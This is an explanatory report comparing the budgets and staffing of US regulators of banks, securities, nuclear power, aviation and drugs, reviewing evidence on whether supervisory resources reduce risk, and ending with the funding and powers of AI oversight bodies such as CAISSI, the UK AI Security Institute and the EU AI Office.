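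The OCC had about 3,500 employees for the roughly 1,000 banks it supervised in 2024, or 3.5 per bank. The SEC has one employee for every eight registrants. Much of this difference reflects the agencies' different goals. The OCC has to judge whether every bank is sound, because a failure can cost the deposit insurance fund billions and spread to other banks. The SEC mostly checks whether firms treat their clients honestly, and a small adviser's collapse rarely threatens anyone else.

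The OCC's assessments rise with a bank's assets, but at a lower rate for each additional dollar. Banks in poor condition pay a surcharge because they take more of the examiners' time. When banks grow, the OCC's income grows without a vote in Congress. Under Section 31, growth in trading lowers the fee rate instead of raising the SEC's income.

Congress requires the Federal Reserve to charge large banking companies for the cost of supervising them, but the Federal Reserve passes that money to the Treasury. It pays its supervisors out of its own income, mostly interest on the securities it holds. Like the OCC, it needs no annual appropriation, so examiners at both agencies keep working during a government shutdown.

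### What the Silicon Valley Bank review blamed

Bank supervision had stable funding but still did not keep up with the banks. Silicon Valley Bank, a California lender to technology companies, failed on 10 March 2023. Its parent company had grown from $71 billion in assets in 2019 to more than $211 billion in 2021. The bank had put much of its depositors' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. Customers withdrew $42 billion on 9 March and were trying to withdraw another $100 billion the next day.

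Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, published *Review of the Federal Reserve's Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank* seven weeks later. It found that the Federal Reserve's supervisory headcount fell by 3 percent between 2016 and 2022, while the banking sector's assets grew by 37 percent. On those figures, each supervisor had about 41 percent more assets to cover. This is a rough measure, since other agencies also supervise banks and a bank that doubles in size doesn't need twice as many examiners. But the Federal Reserve could have afforded more supervisors and chose not to hire them.

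Barr's review put most of the blame elsewhere:

- The bank's directors and managers failed to manage basic risks. When the bank's own models showed that rising interest rates could hurt it, managers changed the assumptions in the models.
- Supervisors didn't fully appreciate how vulnerable the bank had become as it grew. In 2021 the Federal Reserve moved it from a group of smaller regional banks to a group with stricter supervision, and the change of teams delayed some assessments.
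- Supervisors were slow to act on the problems they did find. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks.
- The Federal Reserve had loosened its rules for banks of this size after a 2018 law, and its leaders had encouraged a less assertive approach. Staff told the reviewers that they felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before reaching a conclusion.

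The 31 findings are strong evidence that understaffing alone does not explain the failure. Examiners had found many weaknesses, including in the bank's management of cash and interest-rate risk, but they let its managers take months to respond. In August 2022 they began preparing a formal agreement to make the bank fix some of its problems, but they still hadn't issued it when the bank failed. A larger team might have worked faster, but it would have had the same instructions from above. Barr also accepted that stricter rules and supervision might not have prevented the failure, though they would probably have made the bank more resilient.

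An obvious weakness of the review was that the Federal Reserve was investigating itself. Michelle Bowman, another board member, complained that a single board member had overseen the work and that it relied on a limited number of unattributed interviews. She wanted an independent investigation, and argued that supervisors had spent too much time on banks' internal procedures and too little on the financial risks that caused this one to fail. If she was right, the Federal Reserve could have supervised the bank better with the same number of people.

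Bowman succeeded Barr as vice chair for supervision in 2025 and acted on this view. That October, Bowman told staff the board's supervision and regulation division would shrink by about 30 percent by the end of 2026, from nearly 500 people to about 350. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks, had announced in April that it would cut about 1,250 jobs, a fifth of its workforce.

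The Federal Reserve's cut will change the number of examiners per bank by much less than 30 percent. The division that Bowman is shrinking sets policy and oversees supervision from Washington, while most of the examiners assigned to banks work for the twelve regional Reserve Banks.

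## How do the four industries compare on the same scale?

Oversight of nuclear reactors costs about $19 for every $1,000 of plant revenue. The equivalent is about $4.50 for aviation safety, $4.40 for the FDA's drug programme and $2.60 for the SEC. Nuclear power also has the highest staffing ratio, with about 18 NRC employees for every 1,000 people in the industry, against three or four at the SEC. These gaps depend heavily on what is counted in each ratio, and a different choice can change the result tenfold or more.

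### Sizing the industries

Securities firms are the easiest to measure because they report their finances to regulators. The 3,184 brokers registered with FINRA had revenue of $776.8 billion in 2025, and the securities industry had 1,166,400 jobs, according to the industry's trade association, SIFMA (2026).

The figures for the other three industries are round estimates for the mid-2020s. They are precise enough to show that $19 is higher than $4.50, but too rough to rank $4.50 against $4.40.

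| Industry | Annual revenue | Jobs | Research spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear generation | about $35 billion | about 70,000 | very little |
| Airlines and aircraft manufacture | about $400 billion | about 1 million | about $25 billion |
| Prescription drugs | about $400 billion | about 350,000 | about $100 billion |
| Securities firms | $776.8 billion | 1,166,400 | no comparable figure |

Many reactors belong to utilities that sell power from several sources together, so nuclear revenue has to be estimated from output and price. US reactors generate about 780 million megawatt-hours a year, which at $45 per megawatt-hour comes to about $35 billion.

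The aviation figure combines about $250 billion for airlines with $150 billion for makers of civil aircraft and parts. It leaves out repair stations and flight schools, which the FAA also oversees. The aviation jobs and research figures include some military work, because many factories and engineers serve both markets. The drug revenue figure subtracts rebates and excludes generics, but the drug jobs figure includes generic manufacturers.

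Research spending is a useful denominator only where companies develop new products for a regulator to assess. The FDA's drug programme costs about $18 for every $1,000 that drug companies spend on research. The FAA's Aircraft Certification Service, which approves designs and oversees factories, has $379.2 million in fiscal year 2026, according to a letter from AIA, the manufacturers' trade association. That is about $15 per $1,000 of aerospace research. Both figures are much closer to nuclear power's $19 than the drug and aviation ratios based on revenue are, though the nuclear figure is per $1,000 of sales.

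### The four regulators in one table

| Regulator and fiscal year | Budget | Staff | Entities | Budget per $1,000 of revenue | Staff per 1,000 industry jobs | Staff per entity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRC, operating reactors (2026) | $682 million | 1,237 | 95 reactors | $19 | 18 | 13 |
| FAA, Aviation Safety (2026) | $1,800 million | 7,477 | 15,071 certificate holders | $4.50 | 7.5 | 0.5 |
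| FDA, drug review (2025) | $1,759 million | 5,153 | 157 applications | $4.40 | 15 | 33 |
| SEC, whole agency (2026 estimate) | $2,032 million | 4,024 | 34,000 registrants | $2.60 | 3.5 | 0.12 |

The SEC's row works like this:

- $2,032 million ÷ $776,800 million = 0.0026, or $2.60 for every $1,000 of revenue
- 4,024 staff ÷ 1,166.4 thousand jobs = 3.5 staff per 1,000 jobs
- 4,024 staff ÷ 34,000 registrants = 0.12 staff per registrant, or one for every eight

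Even this row is mismatched, because the revenue covers only brokers, while the SEC also oversees investment advisers, funds and public companies. Adding advisers' fees to the denominator would lower the $2.60 figure.

The staff column isn't uniform either. The NRC's 1,237 includes only mission-direct staff, while the other three rows also include managers and support staff. Adding them for the reactor programme would raise the NRC's figure from 18 to about 23 per 1,000 jobs and widen its lead. The FDA's row counts applications because its drug programme reviews products and doesn't license companies, so its 33 staff can't be compared directly with the NRC's 13.

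### Why nuclear power gets so much more

The NRC has 110 times as many staff per entity as the SEC, mostly because the entities it regulates are larger. A reactor earns about $370 million in revenue a year, roughly 16 times the $23 million per registrant that results from dividing brokers' revenue among all the SEC's registrants. Per dollar of revenue, the NRC has about seven times as many staff as the SEC, which accounts for the rest of the gap.

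Averages per firm also hide how much firms differ in size. FINRA (2026) reports that at the end of 2025 the median brokerage firm had 12 registered representatives and the mean was 203. The 155 largest firms, 5 percent of the total, had 83 percent of the representatives. A regulator could sensibly assign most of its examiners to those firms without changing the average number of examiners per firm.

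Hazard is the obvious explanation for the remaining sevenfold difference in staff for the same revenue, since a severe reactor accident could contaminate a region for decades. It would also explain why nuclear power's ratio is so far from the other three. But the revenue ratio is a poor measure of hazard because it changes with the price of electricity. For the same reactors, the NRC's ratio would be $29 with electricity at $30 a megawatt-hour and under $10 at $90. Nuclear power would still rank first at either price.

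Economies of scale would produce much the same ranking. Every regulator needs lawyers, computers and people to write rules, however small its industry is. Securities firms earn 22 times as much as nuclear plants, yet the SEC's budget is only three times what the NRC spends on operating reactors. If that pattern held generally, an industry twice as large would have a regulator whose budget was only 28 percent bigger. The NRC's support costs barely fell when it lost staff, which is some direct evidence of fixed costs. But the smallest of the four industries also has the most dangerous sites, so this comparison can't separate the effects of hazard and scale.

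Requiring approval before use seems to affect regulators' resources less than one might expect. The SEC is the only one of the four that mostly doesn't approve products in advance, and it has the lowest revenue ratio, but adding FINRA's $1.4 billion raises the securities figure to $4.40, level with drugs and aviation. Application reviews take up only about a tenth of the FDA drug programme's staff, although the power to approve drugs also creates other work and may still account for some of the cost.

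Delegation could explain why the FAA has half as many staff per 1,000 jobs as the FDA's drug programme. With its 8,452 individual designees included, the FAA has 16 per 1,000 jobs, close to the FDA's 15. But if the designees spent only a fifth of their time on delegated work, the figure would be about nine, and delegation would explain less than half of the gap.

Four industries are too few to calculate how much each of at least five plausible causes contributes. The safest conclusion is that, relative to industry size, nuclear oversight is unusually expensive and the other three regulators cost broadly similar amounts once FINRA is included.

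### How much the choice of figures matters

Replacing one number in a row can change the result far more than any error in the estimates above.

| Change | Original ratio | New ratio | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAA: whole agency instead of Aviation Safety | $4.50 | $56 | 12.5 times higher |
| SEC: examinations division only | $2.60 | $0.61 | 4.3 times lower |
| SEC: FINRA's spending included | $2.60 | $4.40 | 1.7 times higher |
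| SEC: market value of US shares instead of revenue | $2.60 | $0.03 | 89 times lower |
| SEC: value of share trading instead of revenue | $2.60 | $0.01 | 267 times lower |

The first row uses the FAA's full 2026 budget of $22.57 billion, as reported by Broderick in *FAA Budget Request Is Slight Reduction From Current Year*. That total includes air traffic control, which makes aviation appear to get nearly three times as much oversight as nuclear power relative to revenue. Comparing agency totals therefore puts the two industries in the wrong order.

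The trading figure is based on FINRA's daily average for 2025, $828.1 billion of shares in US-listed companies and funds, which comes to $207 trillion over 250 trading days. The SEC's budget is about one cent for every $1,000 traded.

Each of these denominators is valid. Trading volume suits a regulator that looks for manipulation, because more trades mean more to monitor. Revenue is better for judging what the industry can afford. It would be a mistake to apply a ratio based on one industry's trading volume to another industry's revenue.

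The choice of denominator also affects how a ratio changes from year to year. The average value of daily share trading rose 36 percent in 2025, while brokers' revenue rose 7.5 percent. If the SEC's budget had stayed constant, its ratio to trading value would have fallen by 26 percent and its ratio to brokers' revenue by 7 percent.

Over a longer period, revenue can be the less stable measure. Brokers' revenue nearly doubled between 2021 and 2025, from $398.5 billion to $776.8 billion, while their pre-tax profit rose by a quarter and the number of registered representatives by 4 percent. Much of the extra revenue was probably interest, since rates rose sharply in 2022 and 2023 and brokers lend and borrow heavily. If a regulator's budget had stayed constant, its ratio to industry revenue would have nearly halved even though the industry gained few people.

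Denominators can also change after publication. *Top 10 Takeaways from SIFMA's 2025 Capital Markets Fact Book* (Bentsen, 2025) gave brokers' 2024 revenue as $641.0 billion. FINRA's latest figure for the same year is $722.3 billion, 13 percent more. FINRA regularly revises its historical data, which may explain the difference.

Counts of entities are no more reliable. Gensler (2024), then the SEC's chairman, told Congress that the agency oversaw about 40,000 entities, which probably include some 7,400 public companies. For the FAA, the ratio is one employee for every two certificate holders, but one for every 41 aircraft if the country's 308,793 registered aircraft are counted instead. The FDA's drug programme has 33 staff per application but fewer than two for each marketed product subject to an annual fee. At current rates, the fees imply about 2,900 such products.

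A reorganization can change a regulator's staff count without changing the work being done. In January 2026 the FAA announced a new agency-wide office for managing safety risks. About 200 Aviation Safety employees, none of them inspectors or engineers, will move to it. The move will reduce Aviation Safety's staff count by nearly 3 percent and lower a ratio based on that count.

### Have the regulators kept pace since 1980?

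The best long-run series is in *Regulators' Budget* (Febrizio and Warren, 2020), which tracks spending and staff at 77 federal agencies back to 1960. According to an earlier edition (Dudley and Warren, 2018), the spending figures include money from fees, so a switch from taxes to fees doesn't look like a cut. The 2020 edition is the newest on the project's website, and its actual figures end in 2019.

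| | Staff, 1980 | Staff, 2000 | Staff, 2010 | Staff, 2019 | Change in staff, 1980–2019 | Spending in 2019 relative to 1980, after inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRC | 3,114 | 2,735 | 3,976 | 2,862 | −8% | 0.8 times |
| FAA | 6,251 | 6,319 | 6,424 | 5,628 | −10% | 1.8 times |
| FDA | 8,045 | 8,900 | 12,467 | 15,903 | +98% | 5.8 times |
| SEC | 2,050 | 2,841 | 3,748 | 4,350 | +112% | 7.5 times |

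The NRC, FDA and SEC figures cover whole agencies, but the FAA figure covers only part of the agency, since air traffic control alone employs far more than 6,000 people. The FAA figure can show a trend, but it doesn't match the 7,477 staff in the comparison table.

Nuclear and aviation oversight clearly did not keep pace with the industries' growth. The United States had about 70 reactors in 1980 and 96 at the end of 2019, and their output roughly tripled because the newer ones were larger and all of them ran for more of the year. NRC staff per reactor fell from about 44 to 30, though the 1980 ratio was inflated because the agency was responding to the Three Mile Island accident and had dozens of plants under construction to license. Airlines carried about three times as many passengers in 2019 as in 1980, while the FAA's regulatory staff shrank by a tenth.

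The FDA's spending grew nearly sixfold after inflation, but Americans' spending on prescription drugs grew about tenfold, so even the FDA fell behind relative to drug sales. Part of the FDA's growth also paid for new duties, including regulating tobacco from 2009. Higher drug prices account for some of the gap between FDA spending and drug sales, but they don't add to reviewers' work.

Budgets grew much faster than staff at three of the four agencies. After inflation, the FAA spent twice as much per employee in 2019 as in 1980, the FDA three times as much and the SEC three and a half times as much. Computer systems, contractors and higher pay for specialists probably explain most of this increase. Funding a regulator at a 1980 budget ratio would therefore pay for far fewer staff today.

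Funding and staffing can also diverge within a single year. In June 2025 the SEC's chairman, Atkins (2025), asked Congress for $2.149 billion, the same as in the previous two years, but expected to have 447 fewer FTEs.

Fees may have helped some regulators grow. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Regulators' Budget* page, commenting on the 2018 budget, notes that agencies with some fee income were generally growing faster than those that relied on general funding. The FDA's staff doubled after drug companies began paying fees in 1992, but the NRC had fewer staff in 2019 than in 1990 despite decades of charging fees. A larger FDA gives drug companies faster reviews, whereas the owners of running reactors gain little from a larger NRC.

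The gap in securities has widened again since 2019. The SEC had 4,616 FTEs in 2017 and expects 4,024 in 2026, a fall of 13 percent. Over roughly the same period, the number of registered investment advisers rose from 12,000 to 16,300. The SEC has gone from one employee for every 2.6 advisers to one for every four.

The NRC's budget may soon shrink as well. Its *Congressional Budget Justification* (2026) requests about $892 million for fiscal year 2027, 8 percent less than in 2026. If the cut fell evenly across the agency's programmes and the plants' revenue stayed the same, spending on reactor oversight would drop from $19 to about $18 per $1,000 of revenue. That would still be four times the figure for aviation or drugs.

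## Do regulators with more resources do a better job?

According to the best studies, banks take fewer risks when supervisors spend more time on them, and losing most of a supervisory staff can be very expensive. Nearly all of this evidence comes from banking, and none of it shows how much supervision is enough. Regulators with plenty of staff have missed serious dangers, as the NRC did at an Ohio reactor in 2002.

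### Why simple comparisons mislead

Regulators send more people where they expect trouble. The Federal Reserve spends more than three times as many hours on banks with its worst ratings as on those with its best. A simple comparison of hours with failures would therefore show that closely supervised banks fail more often, which could make supervision look harmful. Manela (2018), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, adds that a weak economy can make banks riskier and reduce supervision at the same time.

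Following one regulator over time doesn't show whether more resources help, because disasters lead to bigger budgets. Jackson and Roe (2009) point out in *Public and Private Enforcement of Securities Laws* that Congress cut the SEC's funding during the stock market boom of the 1990s and raised it after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron. If companies then behaved better, it might have been because the scandal frightened them, not because the SEC had more money.

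Researchers therefore look for cases where a regulator's resources changed for some reason unrelated to the risks it was overseeing.

### A district that lost its supervisors

In September 1983 the Federal Home Loan Bank of Little Rock moved to Dallas. It supervised thrifts in Texas, Arkansas and three other states. Thrifts, or savings and loan associations, took deposits and lent mostly to home buyers. Texas had wanted the office for decades, and the move had nothing to do with the health of the thrifts. The bank offered little help with relocating, and 37 of the 48 people in its supervision division resigned. Only two of those who stayed worked in the field. They divided almost 500 thrifts between them as the industry headed into a crisis, whereas later in that crisis a supervisor would normally have no more than three.

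Kandrac and Schlusche (2018), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, compared federally chartered thrifts in the district with those elsewhere, before and after the move. Both groups had to follow the same federal rules, so the comparison separates the effect of supervision from that of regulation.

| Outcome | Change relative to thrifts elsewhere |
|---|---|
| Risky property investments as a share of assets | Up 3.5 to 5 percentage points on average, and over 7 by the end of 1985 |
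| Total assets | Up 15 to 21 percent |
| Reported capital as a share of assets | Up 0.2 to 0.4 points |
| Capital without accounting devices, as a share of assets | Down about 1 point |

The risky investments were mainly in commercial property, land development and construction, which Congress had only recently opened to thrifts. Thrifts in the district also made heavier use of items such as goodwill and deferred losses, which was the only reason they appeared to have more capital to absorb losses.

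Oil prices were falling and parts of the district depended on oil, so Kandrac and Schlusche checked whether this explained the result. The result held when they compared Arkansas with neighbouring Missouri, neither of which produced much oil, and when they left out Texas. Commercial banks in the same district, which had different supervisors, showed no similar change. In early 1986 other districts lent the region 250 supervisors and examiners for six weeks, and the increase in risky investment stopped.

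Kandrac and Schlusche estimate that the loss of supervision caused about 24 extra failures, which cost the deposit insurance fund $5.4 billion. Even at $200,000 a year each, keeping the 37 employees for two more years would have cost about $15 million. The $5.4 billion figure is rough, because it comes from multiplying the 24 failures by the average cost of a failure in the district, which had the most expensive thrift failures in the country. But those failures were expensive partly because supervision was weak. Failed thrifts there were about three times as likely as those elsewhere to have already fallen below the minimum capital requirement a year before they closed, so they had longer to run up losses.

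This is strong evidence that supervision matters, but it is a poor guide to the effect of a smaller cut. The division lost 77 percent of its staff at once, when many thrifts had little capital and were entering businesses they didn't understand. The SEC's loss of 18 percent of its staff in 2025 was about a quarter as large, but the damage may not be proportionally smaller.

### Banks that get extra attention

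Smaller differences in supervision also seem to matter. Each of the twelve regional Federal Reserve Banks supervises the banking companies in its own district, and its staff spend extra time on the largest ones, so a bank that is among the largest in its district gets more attention than a bank of the same size in a district with larger banks.

*The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2016) matched top-ranked banks with similar banks that ranked lower in other districts. The top-ranked banks had 15 to 25 percent fewer non-performing loans relative to their lending. A 20 percent increase in supervisory hours was associated with 9 to 10 percent less volatile earnings, a reduction in risk about equal to that from adding 1.5 to 2 percentage points of capital. The difference in risk was largest during downturns.

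Closer supervision didn't seem to hurt these banks much. They were as profitable as their matches and grew at a similar rate, although some earlier research had linked tougher examinations to slower lending. However, the biggest bank in a district might be cautious whoever supervises it, because a bank with a dominant local business has more to lose. Hirtle and colleagues tried to control for this but couldn't rule it out.

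However, a 2014 study by Sumit Agarwal and colleagues found no relationship between the number of examiners and how lenient bank regulators were, as Kandrac and Schlusche acknowledge.

### How much does an extra hour achieve?

*Resource Allocation in Bank Supervision* (Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend, 2021) uses the Federal Reserve's records of working hours to estimate the effect of additional hours. The estimate relies partly on the same differences in district rank, and partly on two other facts: a bank gets less attention when others in its district need more, and small, sound banks can go two years between examinations.

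Researchers found that doubling the hours regulators spend on a bank would reduce its chance of severe stress in the following year by 2.3 percentage points, from an average of 5.3 percent. Severe stress means that the bank fails or gets one of the two worst ratings. For banks that already had one of those ratings, the reduction would be 8 percentage points.

A bank that is 10 percent larger needs only about 6 percent more supervision for the same effect. If this holds over a wide range, a bank ten times as large needs about four times as many supervisory hours (10^0.6 ≈ 4). The Federal Reserve gives it about ten times as many, because its supervisors worry much more about a large bank failing. Setting supervision in direct proportion to a company's size therefore includes a judgment that large companies deserve extra protection.

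How a regulator divides its staff can matter as much as the total. After 2008, the Federal Reserve increased its hours at large banks by roughly 90 percent and cut them at small banks by about 20 percent, after allowing for changes in size and risk. Eisenbach and colleagues estimate that this made large banks safer but raised the average risk across all banks. The shift may still have been right, because the failure of one very large bank can damage many others.

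Economists at the Federal Reserve wrote or co-wrote all three of these studies. That doesn't make the results wrong, but the Federal Reserve is itself a supervisor, and two of the studies depend on internal records that outsiders can't easily check.

### Evidence on the SEC and the cuts of 2025

There is less evidence outside banking. Lohse, Pascalau and Thomann (2014), in *Public enforcement of securities market rules*, studied the SEC from shortly after the Second World War until 2010. They found that when its budget grew, the agency became more active and companies complied better with the rules. This supports the banking results, but SEC budgets often rise after scandals, so it is hard to separate the effect of the money from that of the scandal.

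The federal staff cuts of 2025 may eventually provide better evidence, though no study yet seems to have measured their effect on safety or compliance. A study could compare investment advisers, whose examiners work for the SEC, with brokers, whose main examiners work for FINRA and were not part of the federal cuts. Policy changes will complicate any such comparison. The NRC and the Federal Reserve have changed how they supervise while also losing staff, whereas the thrifts in the Little Rock district kept the same rules when they lost their supervisors.

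The results could also take years to appear. Risky investment by the thrifts rose within months of the move to Dallas, but many of the failures came several years later.

### What comparisons between countries can show

Countries differ widely in how many people they employ to regulate securities. In the mid-2000s, Canada had nearly 39 regulatory staff per million people and Spain had just over eight, although their economies were about the same size.

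Jackson and Roe used such differences to challenge an influential 2006 study by Rafael La Porta and colleagues. The study scored regulators on their legal powers, found that the scores did little to explain the size of stock markets, and concluded that lawsuits and disclosure rules mattered more. The World Bank gave governments similar advice. Jackson and Roe thought legal powers were a poor measure because a regulator needs staff to use them. France's regulator, for example, scored well on powers, but its budget relative to the economy was about a third of the average.

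Jackson and Roe replaced the legal scores with two ratios, staff per million people and budget relative to GDP. Their main sample had staffing figures for 38 countries and budgets for 34. Countries with better-resourced regulators had larger stock markets, more trading, more listed companies and more new share offerings. The staffing ratio was statistically significant in 19 of 20 regressions that also controlled for factors such as national wealth, the efficiency of the courts, and rules on disclosure and liability. But the regressions all used the same few dozen countries, so they were not independent tests, and the results weakened when Jackson and Roe reduced the influence of unusual countries.

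Enforcement may affect markets, but markets may also affect enforcement. A large stock market creates many investors, who vote for politicians willing to protect them. Jackson and Roe expected the influence to run both ways, and their statistical attempts to separate the two effects were inconclusive. In *Public Enforcement of Securities Laws Is Effective* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024), Jackson and Jeffery Zhang argue that newer research has settled the question, and that enforcement affects markets rather than the reverse. Some of the research they cite shows that the SEC's actions affect markets, but it doesn't rule out an effect in the other direction.

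Jackson and Roe's ratios also compare a regulator's resources with the size of the country rather than the size of the industry it oversees. If two countries have equal GDP, but one has a stock market twice as large and a regulator twice as large, Jackson and Roe would count its regulator as twice as well resourced, even though both regulators have the same budget for each dollar of shares they oversee. Their results therefore suggest that countries with large markets also have large regulators, but not that a higher ratio of regulator to industry is better.

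Countries also use similar resources differently. Jackson and Roe note that the US and the UK had similar levels of resources, but the US punished more firms while the UK relied more on informal supervision. Jackson's earlier paper, *Variation in the Intensity of Financial Regulation* (2005), found far more intense enforcement of securities law in the US than in the UK or Germany. Columbia law professor John Coffee argued in 2007 that this enforcement helps explain why investors pay more for shares in foreign companies that also list in the US. But those companies chose to accept stricter enforcement, so they may already have been more trustworthy.

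### Davis-Besse and the limits of staffing

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressurized cooling water. It was the most serious safety problem at a US nuclear plant since Three Mile Island.

The NRC wasn't short of people by the standards of other regulators. In 2000 it had about 26 employees per reactor, counting the whole agency, and inspectors based at the plant. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) concluded in *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) that the agency should have found or prevented the corrosion. NRC inspectors knew about signs of leakage and corrosion, but they didn't recognise their importance or fully pass the information on. GAO noted that the NRC had also let the plant postpone a shutdown meant to check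 for cracked tubes. CBS News' *Nuke Plant Risk Miscalculated?* reports that the auditors said the agency had miscalculated the risk of this delay.

The NRC (2004) objected that a draft of the audit was unbalanced. An internal NRC review had found gaps in inspection staffing at the plant in the late 1990s, so resources may have played some part. But an extra inspector would have helped only if they had understood what the others had already seen. The FAA had a similar problem at Boeing, where it did far more audits than its rules required, as did supervisors at Silicon Valley Bank, who had found many of the weaknesses before the bank failed.

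More demanding oversight can also reduce the number of new products without making them much better or safer. The economist Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that the number of new drugs introduced each year in the US fell by more than half after a 1962 law required companies to prove that their drugs worked. The decline had begun before the law passed. Peltzman also saw little sign that the drugs had become better on average. More recently, the economist Parker Rogers studied types of medical device that the FDA had moved to lighter regulation. Companies developed more new devices of these types after the change, and the rate of serious injuries and deaths from faulty devices did not measurably rise.

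Peltzman and Rogers measured the effect of stricter rules, not of more staff. A larger staff can apply a strict rule faster, as the FDA did after drug companies began paying it fees. Peltzman and Rogers's work is therefore better evidence against copying an older regulator's approval requirements than against copying its staffing.

### Are existing ratios too low or too high?

The strongest argument that they are too low comes from banking. Eisenbach and colleagues estimated what would happen if the Federal Reserve had raised its 2017 supervision budget of $1.6 billion by 1 percent:

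- The increase would cost $16 million.
- It would reduce the average bank's chance of failure by 0.012 percentage points.
- The banks held $19 trillion in assets, and bankruptcy typically costs about 12 percent of a bank's assets.
- The expected saving would therefore be 0.00012 × 12 percent × $19 trillion, or about $270 million.

The saving is 17 times the cost. The Federal Reserve also relies on the work of two other bank regulators. Raising their budgets by 1 percent as well would bring the cost to $47 million, still less than a fifth of the saving.

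This calculation assumes that extra supervision reduces the risk of failure as much at the largest banks, which hold most of the assets, as at the average bank. If the reduction weighted by assets were only a tenth as large, the saving would be $27 million, less than the cost for all three regulators. The calculation also leaves out what banks spend answering examiners' questions and the wider economic damage that a bank failure can cause. It makes a reasonable case for somewhat more bank supervision, but it doesn't show how much more.

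Some evidence goes against the idea that regulators with more resources do a better job. Jackson found that the US spent substantially more on financial regulation than most other countries, even after adjusting for the size of its markets. Nuclear plants became safer over the decades in which the number of NRC staff per reactor fell by about a third. Neither fact proves that the US had too many regulators, because other countries may have spent too little and nuclear companies may have become better at running their plants. Jackson also found no well-developed theory of how much financial regulation is best.

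A regulator's resource ratio also depends on how recently something went wrong. The Federal Reserve's supervisory staff grew by roughly half after the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009. A legislature that had used the Federal Reserve's 2007 staffing as a benchmark would have set its own too low. Eisenbach and colleagues estimate that bank distress would have been about 10 percent lower during the crisis and the years just after it if the Federal Reserve had entered the crisis with its 2014 resources.

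Existing ratios are therefore weak evidence of how many resources a regulator needs. They show what governments have been willing to spend, often in response to a disaster. They can still help a legislature notice that a proposed regulator would have almost no staff for the size of its industry, which the Little Rock case suggests is dangerous. To decide whether a regulator has enough staff, a legislature needs to know how much harm one more employee would prevent. Economists can estimate this for banks because some loans go bad every year. Serious reactor accidents are too rare for the same method, so there is probably less evidence about the right level of spending for nuclear power than for banking, even though nuclear power has the highest revenue ratio of the four industries.

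## What is spent on AI oversight now, and what do task-by-task estimates say it needs?

Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the US government's centre for testing advanced AI in fiscal year 2026, less than the NRC spends on two reactors. The most detailed public estimate is that the centre needs $84 million a year to do the jobs the administration has given it. Neither sum covers enforcement, because the centre has no power to compel AI companies to act.

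### Who tests models and who can enforce rules

The centre was called CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, until autumn 2026, and is now CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the US Commerce Department, and tests models that companies agree to share. The UK's AI Security Institute works in much the same way but has far more money. The EU AI Office and a new office in New York State have legal powers over developers.

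| Body | Latest annual budget | Staff | Power over developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | Up to $10 million (FY 2026), plus about $5 million from a loan | Unclear | None |
| UK AI Security Institute | £60 million (2026/27) | More than 100 technical staff | None |
| EU AI Office | Part of the European Commission's budget | More than 125 (2025) | Can demand information and test models; the Commission can fine |
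| New York's RAISE Act office | Unclear | Unclear | Can make rules and enforce some duties from January 2027 |

The UK's science ministry, DSIT (2025), budgeted £66 million for the British institute in 2025/26 and plans to spend £60 million a year after that, until 2029/30, to maintain its current operations. With inflation of 2 percent a year, the last £60 million budget would buy about 6 percent less than the first. An Associated Press report published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), puts CAISSI's $10 million at about an eighth of the British figure.

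Many of the EU AI Office's staff fund research or promote the use of AI, so the number who supervise developers is well below 125. These supervisors have much stronger powers than the American or British testers. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is higher. It can also order a company to withdraw a model from the EU market.

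New York's office will be part of the state's Department of Financial Services. It will share enforcement with the state attorney general, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the department's power to make rules as broad. Large developers will have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The state will charge developers to help pay for the staff who do this work, but it doesn't seem to have announced how many there will be.

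The US government has already forced a company to withdraw a frontier model without having an AI regulator. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used its export control powers to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. In practice, Anthropic had to end all public access (Bullock 2026, *Congress Should Do Something*). Bullock, a researcher on AI law, takes no side on whether the decision was wise, but objects that officials seemed to have been caught by surprise and gave the company no due process.

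### What happened to CAISSI's $10 million

CAISI's 2026 budget is reported as $10 million, $11 million or $15 million, depending on the source. The lowest figure comes from the spending agreement that Congress passed in January 2026. According to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*, the agreement provided "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research but only "up to" $10 million for the centre, so NIST could give the centre less than that.

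The Institute for Progress (IFP), the think tank behind the $84 million estimate, calculated the $15 million figure. The figure includes half of a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for upgrading government technology. The loan was spread over fiscal years 2025 and 2026, so unless something replaces it, CAISI's resources will fall by about a third in 2027.

For 2027 the administration asked Congress to raise CAISI's funding from $11.0 million to $28.0 million, according to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026). IFP gives the request as $27 million. The same budget would have cut NIST's laboratory programmes overall from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. A House bill would give the laboratories slightly less than $729.2 million, so any large increase for CAISI would probably take money from other NIST work.

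Congress had not passed a full-year budget by early December. The Senate's version was still a committee draft on 12 November (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice*, 2026). A stopgap law was funding the government until 11 December (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520*, 2026). Stopgap laws normally hold programmes at the previous year's rate, which for CAISI is about $10 million a year.

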